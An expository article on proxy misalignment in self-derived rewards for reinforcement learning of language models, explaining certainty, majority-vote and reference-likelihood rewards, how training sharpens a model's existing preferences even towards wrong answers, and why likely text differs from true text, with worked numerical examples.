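# Proxy misalignment in self-derived rewards: when a language model's own probabilities reward something other than correctness

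## Rewards that a language model computes from its own outputs

Reinforcement learning from self-derived rewards trains a language model with a reward computed from the model's own probabilities or from agreement among its sampled answers. Researchers use it mainly for reasoning tasks such as mathematics, where a response consists of some working followed by a final answer. The reward is a proxy for correctness, and training can increase the reward while correctness stalls or falls. This divergence is called proxy misalignment.

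### Probabilities, rollouts and advantages

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program draws the next token from that distribution. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it, as Lambert (2025) sets out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training:

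$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\;\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,\,y_1)\;\cdots\;\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{T-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response of $T$ tokens, and $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its probability is their product, 0.36. This product shrinks quickly as responses get longer, and for 200 tokens at 0.95 each it is about 0.000035. Researchers therefore tend to use logarithms or per-token averages.

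In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*, and it defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The *starting policy* is the model before this training. A *rollout* is one response sampled at random from the policy, so the same prompt can produce different rollouts. The training program assigns each rollout a number, the *reward*, and adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to increase the average reward.

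The adjustment usually follows a policy gradient, which, in the reading given by *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), makes actions with above-average expected reward more probable and the rest less so. That calls for an estimate of the average. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheap one: sample several rollouts for the same prompt and take their mean reward as the baseline. The resulting algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), gives rollout $i$ in a group of $G$ the advantage

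$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success gets an advantage of +0.58 and the failure gets −1.73. Lambert explains that every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. If a rollout reaches the correct answer by luck, training therefore also reinforces the bad reasoning that preceded it.

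If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Such groups are common even when the checker is right, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers. The formula also discards the scale of the rewards. Rewards of 0.301, 0.301, 0.301 and 0.300 give nearly the same advantages as 1, 1, 1 and 0, so a trivial difference in reward can change the policy about as much as a large one. The advantages differ slightly because implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator. Some variants leave out the division for reasons like this. Many set-ups also subtract a KL penalty, which grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution has moved from the starting policy's.

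### Why researchers want rewards without labels

Most reasoning training computes its reward using an answer key or, for code, a set of tests, which somebody has to supply. A program extracts the final answer from each rollout and returns 1 if it matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. For code, it runs the model's code against the tests.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give two reasons to look for rewards that don't need human labels. Labelling takes a lot of human work, and more as training moves to harder problems. Reliable labels also become difficult to obtain once a model matches or passes the experts in a specialised field, because the experts cannot always tell whether an answer is right. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, add the case where correctness is ambiguous. They ask an evaluator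 model questions such as "Is the answer correct?" and use its probability of a positive judgment as the reward.

Even when a task has an answer key, there may be no good way to check answers against it. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* that rules can check a number or a program but do poorly on answers in law, chemistry or healthcare, where different wordings may mean the same thing. Gupta and Joshi observe that even in arithmetic, a checker that compares strings may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different.

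The case for a self-derived reward rests on an analogy between the model and a student taking an exam, who cannot look anything up and so keeps revising until the answer feels certain. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), who draw this analogy in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, concede in the same passage that confidence does not guarantee correctness. The analogy holds only to the extent that students who feel certain are right, which varies among students and questions.

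### Three families of reward

An ordinary reward for reasoning requires a trusted answer and a procedure for comparing rollouts with it. Self-derived rewards differ in which of these they omit.

**Certainty rewards** do without both. They score a single rollout by how concentrated the model's token probabilities were while it produced the text. The usual measure is entropy. At position $t$ the model has a distribution $p_t$ over its vocabulary $\mathcal V$, with entropy

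$$H(p_t)=\sum_{w\in\mathcal V}p_t(w)\,\log\frac{1}{p_t(w)}$$

If two tokens share the probability equally, the entropy is 0.69 (in natural logarithms). If one has 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is about 0.06. Prabhudesai and colleagues average over the response and reverse the sign:

$$r_{\text{cert}}(x,y)=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(p_t)$$

The highest value is zero, reached when the model puts all its probability on one token at every step of the rollout. Other certainty rewards use the probability of the sampled text, or the distance of $p_t$ from a uniform distribution. In the averaged form above, the final answer counts only as a few tokens among many. The reward can therefore be computed for an essay as well as for an arithmetic problem, and an answer can score well without being compared with other answers.

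**Agreement rewards** keep the comparison and drop the trusted answer. The method in Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, has become the standard example. The policy produces $N$ rollouts for a problem, a program extracts the final answers and counts them, and the most frequent answer becomes the *pseudo-label*, an answer from the model that training treats as the correct one. Then

$$r_{\text{agree}}(x,y_i)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \operatorname{ans}(y_i)=\operatorname{maj}(y_1,\dots,y_N)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

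The "majority" answer here is the most common one, which may hold far less than half the votes. Zuo and colleagues sample 64 rollouts for the vote and train on 32 of them. A softer version rewards each rollout with the share of the group that agrees with it. Both versions require answers that a program can extract and match, so they work for numbers but not for most free-form writing. The underlying assumption, as He and colleagues put it, is that consistency across samples correlates with correctness. For certainty rewards, the assumption is that confidence correlates with correctness.

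**Reference-likelihood rewards** keep the trusted answer and drop the comparison. They start from a *reference answer* $a^*$, an answer from outside the model that the trainers take to be correct. In the version of Zhou and colleagues, the policy writes its reasoning $z$, the training program puts the reference answer where the model's own answer would have gone, and the reward is the probability that the model gives to it there:

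$$r_{\text{ref}}(x,z)=\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)$$

If the model, after writing out its reasoning, would answer 18 with probability 0.6, and 18 is the reference answer, the reward is 0.6. When exactly one string counts as correct, this reward equals the average reward from an exact-match checker. If the policy sampled many answers after the same reasoning, the checker would return 1 on a fraction $\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)$ of them and 0 on the rest. The likelihood gives that average directly, without the noise from sampling a single answer. Variants use logarithms or averages over the answer's tokens.

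All three rewards are computed from the policy's own outputs, but the reference-likelihood reward also requires the reference answer $a^*$, while certainty and agreement rewards need only the question. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes the same main division, between "intrinsic" rewards that require no ground truth and rewards based on the likelihood of the ground-truth answer.

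### What proxy misalignment means

Let $r^*(x,y)$ be the true reward, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not, and let $\tilde r_\pi(x,y)$ be the self-derived reward, which is computed from the policy $\pi$'s own probabilities or votes. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) states the premise behind training on a proxy, which is that if the proxy is good, raising its expected value should also raise the expected true reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) writes the discrepancy between the two rewards as a residual, $\tilde r-r^*$, and derives that the effect of training on the proxy grows exponentially as the penalty for leaving the starting policy shrinks.

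The size of the residual is a poor guide to harm, though. Add 10 to the reward of every rollout for a problem and the residual becomes enormous, while the group-relative advantages stay exactly as they were. What counts is how the proxy ranks rollouts for the *same* problem. With a perfectly aligned proxy, every correct rollout would earn more than every incorrect one. Proxy misalignment is the departure from that ordering, and a simple summary of it is the gap

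$$g(x)=\mathbb E[\tilde r_\pi\mid\text{correct}]-\mathbb E[\tilde r_\pi\mid\text{incorrect}]$$

taken over the policy's rollouts for problem $x$. A positive gap means that correct rollouts earn more on average. A negative gap means that the reward favours wrong answers. (Where the policy is never right, the gap has no value, and no reward of any kind can pick out a correct rollout.)

Misalignment therefore depends on the reward, the model and the set of problems. For example, suppose a policy gets a problem right in 40% of rollouts and the reward is based on a majority vote. If the other 60% are spread over a dozen different wrong answers, a large enough vote selects the correct one and the gap is +1. If they all give the same wrong answer, the vote selects that answer and the gap is −1, even though the reward formula and the model's accuracy are unchanged. He and colleagues attribute success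 or failure to whether confidence matches correctness on each problem. Training also changes the policy, so a reward that is aligned on a problem at first may not stay aligned.

Random noise in a reward is a different trouble. Gupta and Joshi call an error random when, once the true reward is fixed, it does not depend on the question or the response. Let $\rho^+$ be the rate at which a noisy checker rewards incorrect rollouts and $\rho^-$ the rate at which it rejects correct ones. The expected reward is then

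$$\mathbb E[\tilde r\mid r^*]=\rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

Subtracting the group mean removes the first term and leaves the true signal multiplied by $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$, which equals the gap $g$. With a 10% error rate in each direction, correct rollouts receive an average reward of 0.9 and incorrect ones 0.1. The signal is weaker but still favours correct answers on every problem.

Now take ten problems on which each rollout gives either the correct answer or a single wrong answer, with an agreement reward that is perfect on nine problems and inverted on the tenth. If each problem has the same number of rollouts, 10% of the rewards are again wrong and the average gap is still 0.8. On the tenth problem, however, every update favours the same wrong answer. More rollouts would average out random errors, but here they only make the majority vote more certain to pick the wrong answer, and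 the policy can raise its reward by giving that answer more often.

To measure the divergence, researchers hold back an answer key that the training itself never uses. *Label accuracy* is the share of problems whose pseudo-label is correct. For certainty rewards, He and colleagues take the answer of the most certain rollout as the pseudo-label. *Reward accuracy* is the share of rollouts that receive the reward the true answer would have given them:

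$$\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\tilde r(x_i,y_{ij})=r^*(x_i,y_{ij})\big]$$

for $M$ problems with $N$ rollouts each. It suits rewards of 0 and 1, and has no direct use for an entropy.

Reward accuracy can be high even when the gap is negative and the signal favours a wrong answer. Suppose the most common answer to a problem is wrong and accounts for 20% of the rollouts, the correct answer accounts for 10%, and the other 70% are spread over other wrong answers. The pseudo-label is wrong, but those 70% still correctly receive 0, which Zuo and colleagues call a "Lucky Hit". (He and colleagues illustrate the term with a correct minority answer that receives 0. That looks like a slip, since their own formula counts such a rollout as a mismatch.) Reward accuracy on the problem is therefore 70%, but the gap is negative because all the correct rollouts earn 0 while some incorrect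 ones earn 1.

### One sum, four rollouts

The answer to "What is 20 − 8 ÷ 4?" is 18, because division comes before subtraction. Working from left to right gives 3. The table shows four rollouts and their probabilities, all invented. The group-relative advantage is in brackets after each reward.

| Rollout | Working | Final answer | True reward | Certainty | Agreement | Reference likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
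| A | Division probably comes first: 8 ÷ 4 = 2 | 18 | 1 (+1.73) | −0.50 (−1.26) | 0 (−1) | 0.60 (+0.75) |
| B | 20 − 8 = 12, then 12 ÷ 4 | 3 | 0 (−0.58) | −0.10 (+1.26) | 1 (+1) | 0.02 (−0.99) |
| C | Left to right: 12, then divide by 4 | 3 | 0 (−0.58) | −0.20 (+0.63) | 1 (+1) | 0.02 (−0.99) |
| D | Division comes first: 8 ÷ 4 = 2, so take 2 from 20 | 16 | 0 (−0.58) | −0.40 (−0.63) | 0 (−1) | 0.76 (+1.22) |

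An answer key would strengthen only A. The certainty reward ranks A last, because the model's token probabilities were most spread out on A, and strengthens B most. The agreement reward uses 3 as its pseudo-label and strengthens B and C equally. Label accuracy on this problem is zero under either reward. Reward accuracy for the agreement reward is 25%, because only D gets the same reward as it would from the answer key.

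The reference-likelihood reward also disagrees with the answer key, since it scores D above A even though D's final answer is wrong. This is easier to defend, because D's working was sound and the model would have gone on to 18 about three times in four. The formula ignores the 16, which was an unlucky draw. Both rollouts that divided first score higher than both that did not, and the gap between correct and incorrect rollouts is positive, whereas it is negative under the other two rewards. These results depend entirely on the 18 supplied from outside. If the majority's answer of 3 replaced it, the same formula would give the high rewards to B and C.

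## Why training on such rewards strengthens what the model already believes

Certainty and agreement rewards add no evidence from outside the model, so training on them redistributes probability among responses the model can already produce. Probability moves towards the responses the model already favoured, which researchers call *sharpening*. For agreement rewards, He and colleagues derive a short formula for this shift from a standard training objective, and the formula does not include the correct answer.

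### The optimum of one update

Fix a prompt, and let $\mu$ be the policy that the KL penalty compares with. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from $\mu$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. Add a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

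$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\mu(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}\mu(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}$$

Each response's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and $Z$ rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

Now insert the majority-vote reward. Let $p$ be the total probability, under $\mu$, of rollouts that end in the majority answer. Those rollouts earn 1, so their factor is $e^{1/\beta}$. All others earn 0 and have a factor of 1. The new probability of the majority answer is therefore

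$$p^*=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A full update, which optimises against the same votes until no further improvement is possible, multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. This factor is 2.72 for $\beta=1$ and about 22,000 for $\beta=0.1$. Actual training usually takes one gradient step, then samples new rollouts and votes again, so each round raises the odds by a smaller factor.

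### Four rounds with a wrong majority

Suppose a policy gives a wrong answer in 40% of rollouts, the correct answer in 30%, and a third answer in the other 30%. Take $\beta=1$ and a vote large enough to identify the policy's most common answer. A full update raises the odds of the wrong answer from 0.67 (0.4/0.6) to 1.81, a probability of 64%.

He and colleagues then make the updated policy the new $\mu$ and repeat the vote. The wrong answer's odds grow by the same factor each time, to 4.9, 13.4 and 36.4, and its probability rises to 83%, 93% and 97%. Over all four updates, the correct answer's probability falls from 30% to 18%, 8%, 3% and about 1%. If the 40% answer had been correct, the same updates would have raised accuracy from 40% to 97%.

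The correct answer and the third answer both earn a reward of 0, so their probabilities shrink in proportion. Rollouts that reach the majority answer also keep the same probabilities relative to each other, so training doesn't favor sound working over a lucky guess that reaches the same answer.

After $k$ full rounds, the odds have grown by a factor of $e^{k/\beta}$. Four rounds at $\beta=1$ have the same effect as a single update from the starting policy at $\beta=0.25$. Resetting the comparison policy after each round therefore relaxes the penalty, even though $\beta$ stays the same. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) makes the same point about diffusion models, a different kind of generative model, where repeatedly updating the comparison policy can make the tilt towards high reward accumulate.

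### What the convergence theorem needs

He and colleagues state a theorem that, under this process, the majority answer's probability converges to 1 and its distance from 1 shrinks geometrically at the rate $e^{-1/\beta}$. In the main text, they assume that the majority answer stays the same throughout and that its probability rises in every round.

Those assumptions are too weak for the conclusion. A probability that goes 40%, 45%, 47.5%, 48.75% and so on rises in every round and never reaches 50%. The proof in their appendix uses a stronger condition, that each round covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the full-update optimum. Let $\eta$ be the fraction covered and $\varepsilon=1-p$ the distance still to go. Then

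$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}=\varepsilon\left(1-\eta\,\frac{(e^{1/\beta}-1)\,p}{1+(e^{1/\beta}-1)\,p}\right)$$

The appendix bounds the bracket with an inequality in the wrong direction, but its conclusion still holds. The fraction is smallest when $p$ is smallest, and $p$ never drops below its starting value. The bracket therefore stays below a constant less than 1, so $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

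The stated rate requires full updates ($\eta=1$), and even then it holds only near the end. In the example, the first round reduces the distance to 59% of its previous value and the fourth reduces it to 38% of its previous value, close to the theoretical 37%. If each round made only a tenth of the full update, the distance would shrink by only about 6% per round in late rounds.

He and colleagues test both assumptions on four problems, training on one problem at a time with 1,024 rollouts per vote. Each problem's majority answer started with only 7% to 15% of the rollouts, stayed the same through 50 steps, and finished with 98.5% to 99.8%. This is good evidence that training strengthens the initial majority answer, although ordinary training uses far fewer rollouts (eight, in their default set-up). With eight rollouts in the example above, and ties broken at random, the 40% answer would win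 the vote only about 48% of the time and the correct answer about 26%. When answers have similar shares, chance can therefore decide the early votes, and a moving comparison then reinforces whichever answer won.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that, for problems with two possible answers, this sampling error shrinks exponentially with the number of rollouts. They add that extra rollouts only confirm a wrong majority, and that such a majority generally cannot be identified without outside supervision, because a wrong answer that wins decisively looks as reliable as a right one.

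In a further check, He and colleagues sampled eight rollouts for each of 1,024 prompts, fixed the rewards according to the votes among those rollouts, and made 1,024 updates. The agreement reward reached its maximum of 1, as the formula predicts, but accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell to zero. The formula does not predict this drop, because an exact update would concentrate probability on each training problem's majority answer and leave other problems untouched. The drop came from some other effect in the shared parameters, which the theorem does not cover.

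### A penalty tied to the starting policy

Many training programs keep the starting policy as the comparison throughout, so that $\mu$ never moves. Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026), in *SIMIT*, analyse this case for a model that trains on a single question and then resets. They also prove what He and colleagues assume, that the initial majority stays in front. Let $m$ be the initial majority answer, $a$ any other answer, and $p_0$ the answer probabilities under the starting policy. After an update,

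$$\log\frac{p(m)}{p(a)}=\log\frac{p_0(m)}{p_0(a)}+\frac{r(m)-r(a)}{\beta}$$

The first term on the right is positive because $m$ started ahead. The second cannot be negative because the vote gives the leading answer the highest reward. So $m$ is still ahead after the round, and the same argument applies to the next round.

The size of the shift is now limited. In the example, the first update raises the wrong answer from 40% to 64%. The second starts its calculation from the original 40% again, with the same rewards, so it also gives 64%. Training still suppresses the correct answer, which stays at 18%, well below its original 30%.

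Kaya and colleagues point out that GRPO complicates this by weakening the penalty as the rollouts come to agree. It divides rewards by their standard deviation, which for a majority vote is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and shrinks as agreement grows. Dividing the reward by this standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by it. The table shows the example under all three versions, assuming exact updates and votes that always find the true majority.

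| Round | Comparison moves: wrong / correct | Comparison fixed: wrong / correct | Fixed, with GRPO normalisation: wrong / correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% / 30% | 40% / 30% | 40% / 30% |
| 1 | 64% / 18% | 64% / 18% | 84% / 8% |
| 2 | 83% / 8% | 64% / 18% | 91% / 5% |
| 3 | 93% / 3% | 64% / 18% | 96% / 2% |
| 4 | 97% / 1% | 64% / 18% | 99% / 1% |

With normalisation, a fixed comparison policy no longer limits the wrong answer at $\beta=1$. It does at $\beta=2$, where the same calculation settles at about 66%. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyses the corresponding recursion for rewards from an answer key. The recursion may have several fixed points, which depend on the comparison policy's success rate. A success rate of 1 is almost always one of them. When the reward comes from a majority vote, "success" means agreeing with the majority.

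The penalties researchers use can also be too small for the limit to matter. He and colleagues use no KL penalty in their default runs, and adding one with $\beta=0.005$ delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. At that value $e^{1/\beta}$ is $e^{200}$, a number with 87 digits, so even a fixed comparison would permit almost complete concentration on the majority answer. In such runs, the small size of each gradient step slows sharpening much more than the penalty does.

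Kaya and colleagues also bound the chance that sampling overturns the majority. With $N$ rollouts per round, $T$ rounds, $K$ possible answers and an initial lead of $\delta$ over the runner-up, the probability that the policy's most probable answer ever changes is at most

$$T\,(K-1)\,e^{-N\delta^2/2}$$

For the example's lead of ten percentage points over four rounds, this bound is below 5% with 1,024 rollouts. With 64 rollouts it exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. A second bound covers answers that start with more than half of the probability. If an answer starts with at least 75%, whether it is right or wrong, 32 rollouts per round keep it in front for ten rounds with a probability of at least 98%.

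### Certainty rewards and the likeliest response

Because a certainty reward scores each response separately, it sharpens towards particular pieces of text and not towards a final answer. The simplest case uses the log-probability of a response under the starting policy, $r(y)=\log\pi_0(y)$. Substituting this into the optimum, with $\mu=\pi_0$, gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$, training squares each response's probability and rescales the results to sum to one. In *PowerFlow*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) train models directly towards distributions of this form, and describe majority voting as an extreme version of the same sharpening. With no penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the most likely response. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) found that reinforcement learning towards sharpened distributions was highly unstable, but that sharpening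 when the model answers, without retraining, could compete with training on true rewards.

He and colleagues extend their argument to most certainty rewards using a property they call reward-confidence monotonicity, which means that a more probable response always gets a higher reward. They present the extension as a proof sketch, and the property fails for rewards averaged over tokens. A response of 10 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of 0.35, and one of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.95, has a probability of 0.006, yet the second has the higher average. The direction of sharpening then depends on length as well as probability.

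Sharpening towards likely responses can change the answer a model gives, even though it strengthens what the model already prefers. This can happen because greedy decoding, the usual way to read off a model's single best answer, picks the most likely token at each step and can miss the most likely full response. For example, a response might begin with "First" (probability 0.6) or "Since" (0.4). After "First" there are four continuations, three with probability 0.3 and one with 0.1. After "Since" there are two, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Greedy decoding starts with "First" and ends at a response with total probability 0.18, while the most likely response starts with "Since" and has probability 0.36. Squaring the probability of each full response and rescaling makes "Since" the more likely opening, at 57%. Greedy decoding now gives a different response, and if that response is correct,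 training appears to have fixed an error.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, prove that greedy decoding always finds the most likely response if that response has more than half the probability. They also show that finding the most likely response is very hard in the worst case, even though computing the probability of any given response is easy. Sharpening can therefore uncover a good response that was hard to reach by ordinary decoding, provided that likely responses tend to be good. In their experiments, drawing 50 responses per problem and keeping the most likely one often beat greedy decoding across a range of models and tasks.

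### Sharpening selects among answers the model already gives

The formula for the optimum gives zero probability to any response that has zero probability under $\mu$. Language models rarely assign an exact zero, but training uses only the responses it samples. An answer that appears once in 1,000 rollouts turns up in only about 6% of groups of 64, and when it does, a majority vote gives it a reward of 0.

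Huang and colleagues measure this limit with a coverage coefficient, where $y^*(x)$ is the starting policy's likeliest response to problem $x$:

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb E_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

The coefficient is the average number of samples needed for the most likely response to appear. If that response has probability 0.01 on every problem, the coefficient is 100. For the hardest class of models, any method that only samples responses and computes their probabilities provably needs a number of samples at least proportional to the coefficient. Deliberate exploration during training can reduce this number in favourable cases. But training still moves the model toward the starting policy's most likely response, and exploration doesn't make that response any more correct.

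*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much accuracy models gain by selecting among their own responses. The models were prompted to judge their responses instead of voting, but the update has the same reweighting form. The "generation-verification gap" is the accuracy after reweighting responses by these judgments, minus the accuracy before. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, Qwen-2 models of various sizes had gaps below one percentage point, although the largest answered 41% correctly. A model that doesn't know a fact has little basis for recognising the right answer among its guesses. On small sudoku puzzles, the largest model solved 8.8% and had a gap of 17 points, so reweighting roughly tripled its accuracy. Smaller models had almost no gap on the puzzles, even though checking a sudoku is easier than solving one.

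Song and colleagues repeated the process for several rounds on grade-school mathematics with Qwen-1.5 models of four sizes, and the gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds at every size. Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct, rose for small $k$ and fell for large $k$. The models became more likely to be right on a single attempt, but they stopped giving some correct answers that they used to give occasionally. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and converged on wrong ones. The 30% answer in the example disappeared in the same way.

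### Training on one problem at a time

The most direct look at sharpening comes from training on single problems. He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, separately on each of 25 random problems from MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Each run lasted 100 epochs, with eight rollouts at a time. The reward was the average log-probability of the sampled tokens, so the experiment tests a certainty reward, not voting. The researchers tracked whether greedy decoding gave the correct answer and whether the highest-reward rollout was correct.

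On 22 of the 25 problems, training did not change whether the greedy answer was correct, and only made the model more confident in the answer it already gave. Problems 76 and 131 went from wrong to right, and on both the highest-reward rollout was usually correct during training. Problem 420 went from right to wrong, and its highest-reward rollout alternated between correct and incorrect. The two improvements are consistent with sharpening, because a greedy answer can be wrong while the responses with the highest certainty are right, as in the "First" and "Since" example.

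A second experiment seems to contradict the first. He et al. chose six problems on which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong, trained the model on each one separately with the same settings, and tested it on two problems it had not trained on. The rewards kept favouring wrong answers on the training problems, but greedy decoding went from wrong to right on both test problems.

Both results can hold because the derivation treats each problem as having its own distribution, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for every problem. A gradient step that strengthens a wrong answer on the training problem can also make the model more decisive on other problems, where the answer it favours may be correct. Kaya and colleagues exclude such transfer from their proof for this reason, and note that it can raise a model's accuracy above that of its initial majority votes.

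The test problems, 76 and 131, were the same two that had gone from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly. The model's high-certainty responses to them were already mostly correct, so making it more decisive was likely to help. The experiment therefore shows that training on wrong rewards can improve answers to other problems, but not how often it does. Testing problem 420 in the same way would have shown whether the transfer can also make answers worse.

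Increased decisiveness may not be the only cause. In Song and colleagues' experiments, two of the models gained more accuracy in the first round than their gap could explain. The excess came from learning to write answers in the required format. A model can learn the format from a problem it gets wrong, and would then score better on other problems without reasoning any differently.

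## Why likely text is not the same as true text

Sharpening amplifies the preferences a policy starts with. Most of these come from pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text written by people. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal L(\hat p)=\mathbb E_{x\sim p}\big[-\log\hat p(x)\big]$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the training text and $\hat p$ is the model's distribution. Nothing in this loss refers to truth. Suppose that 70% of the writers who finish a certain sentence repeat a myth and 30% give the facts. A model that copies these proportions has an average loss of 0.61 on the ending. A model that reverses them, and so gives the true ending 70%, has a loss of 0.95, and further training would push it back towards the myth.

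A high probability therefore indicates a typical continuation. It also indicates a true one when most writers are right and word the answer the same way. Some theory leaves out truth altogether. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one well-known mathematical framework for false statements by language models defines a fact as anything the document distribution can produce.

### Common misconceptions

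*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely under the training distribution. Its 817 questions were written so that some people would answer them wrongly because of a misconception. The best model tested, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that you smash a mirror, while the largest said that you would have seven years of bad luck.

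Larger models were generally less truthful. This is expected if models imitate their training text, since larger models fit that text more closely. The 58% is not a general error rate, because Lin and colleagues chose more than half of the questions after discarding candidates that GPT-3 reliably answered correctly. This filter could also have selected questions that confused the model for reasons unrelated to imitation. To check, they asked questions with the same syntax but no misconception, and larger models did better on these.

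In one of their tests, they computed each model's probability for true and false reference answers instead of having it write its own, which comes close to a self-derived reward. No model did significantly better than random guessing, so probability was nearly useless as a guide to truth on these questions.

Later models score much higher on TruthfulQA. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model tested in early 2025, was probably close to human performance on a version with two options per question. Larger models no longer did worse, even among base models, which have only been through pretraining. But base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that much of the improvement came from training after pretraining.

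Multiple-choice scores on this benchmark may also make a model look better than it is. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original version without seeing the questions. The two-option version also contains clues, and *judging by the cover* describes a classifier that separates that version's true answers from its false ones using six surface features, such as word count and the number of negations.

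Open-ended tests avoid that problem. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025) used another model to grade an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model's answers to TruthfulQA, and 70% were judged truthful. *MedRedFlag* (2026) tested GPT-5 on real health questions that contained false assumptions. GPT-5 addressed the assumption in 88% of cases and accommodated it in 73%, so many responses must have done both.

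### One answer in several wordings

A language model can give a wrong answer a higher probability than one wording of the right answer, even when the right answer is more probable across all its wordings. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how different wordings of the same answer divide its probability between them. If the options for the most populous nation in North America are "USA" and "Canada", GPT-3 gives "USA" the higher probability. If "U.S. of A." replaces "USA", GPT-3 gives "Canada" the higher probability, because few people write "U.S. of A."

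Here is an invented case with the same question:

| Response | Probability | After squaring and rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| "United States" | 20% | 24% |
| "USA" | 15% | 14% |
| "United States of America" | 10% | 6% |
| *All three correct wordings* | *45%* | *44%* |
| "Canada" | 30% | 55% |
| 25 other strings, 1% each | 25% | 2% |

The correct answer has a total probability of 45% and "Canada" only 30%, but "Canada" is the most likely single string. The last column shows the result of the sharpening formula for a log-probability reward with $\beta=1$, which squares each response's probability and puts "Canada" ahead of the correct answer. With $\beta=0.5$, the formula cubes the probabilities, and "Canada" leads by 69% to 31%.

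An agreement reward would avoid this error if its program recognised the three wordings as one answer, and would repeat it if the program compared strings. Numerical answers leave less room for the problem. The working before them can still take countless forms, and a certainty reward scores all of it. (Paraphrases of a reference answer cause similar trouble for reference-likelihood rewards.)

Holtzman and colleagues correct for the competition by dividing an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a generic lead-in, such as "the answer is:":

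$$\text{score}(y)=\frac{P(y\mid\text{question})}{P(y\mid\text{lead-in})}$$

Dividing an answer's probability given the question by its probability without the question corrects for rare wording, which lowers both. With the largest GPT-3, this raised accuracy from 33% to 58% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 61% to 67% on CommonsenseQA. On the easier part of ARC, another science test, accuracy fell from 74% to 63%. Rare wording evidently explains many errors on some tests and few on others.

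*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that the competition cannot change the model's choice when the total probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. The top option would then stay ahead even if the runner-up received all of that probability. If the options in the example are "United States" and "Canada", the gap is 10 percentage points and the unlisted strings total 50%, so competition can change the result.

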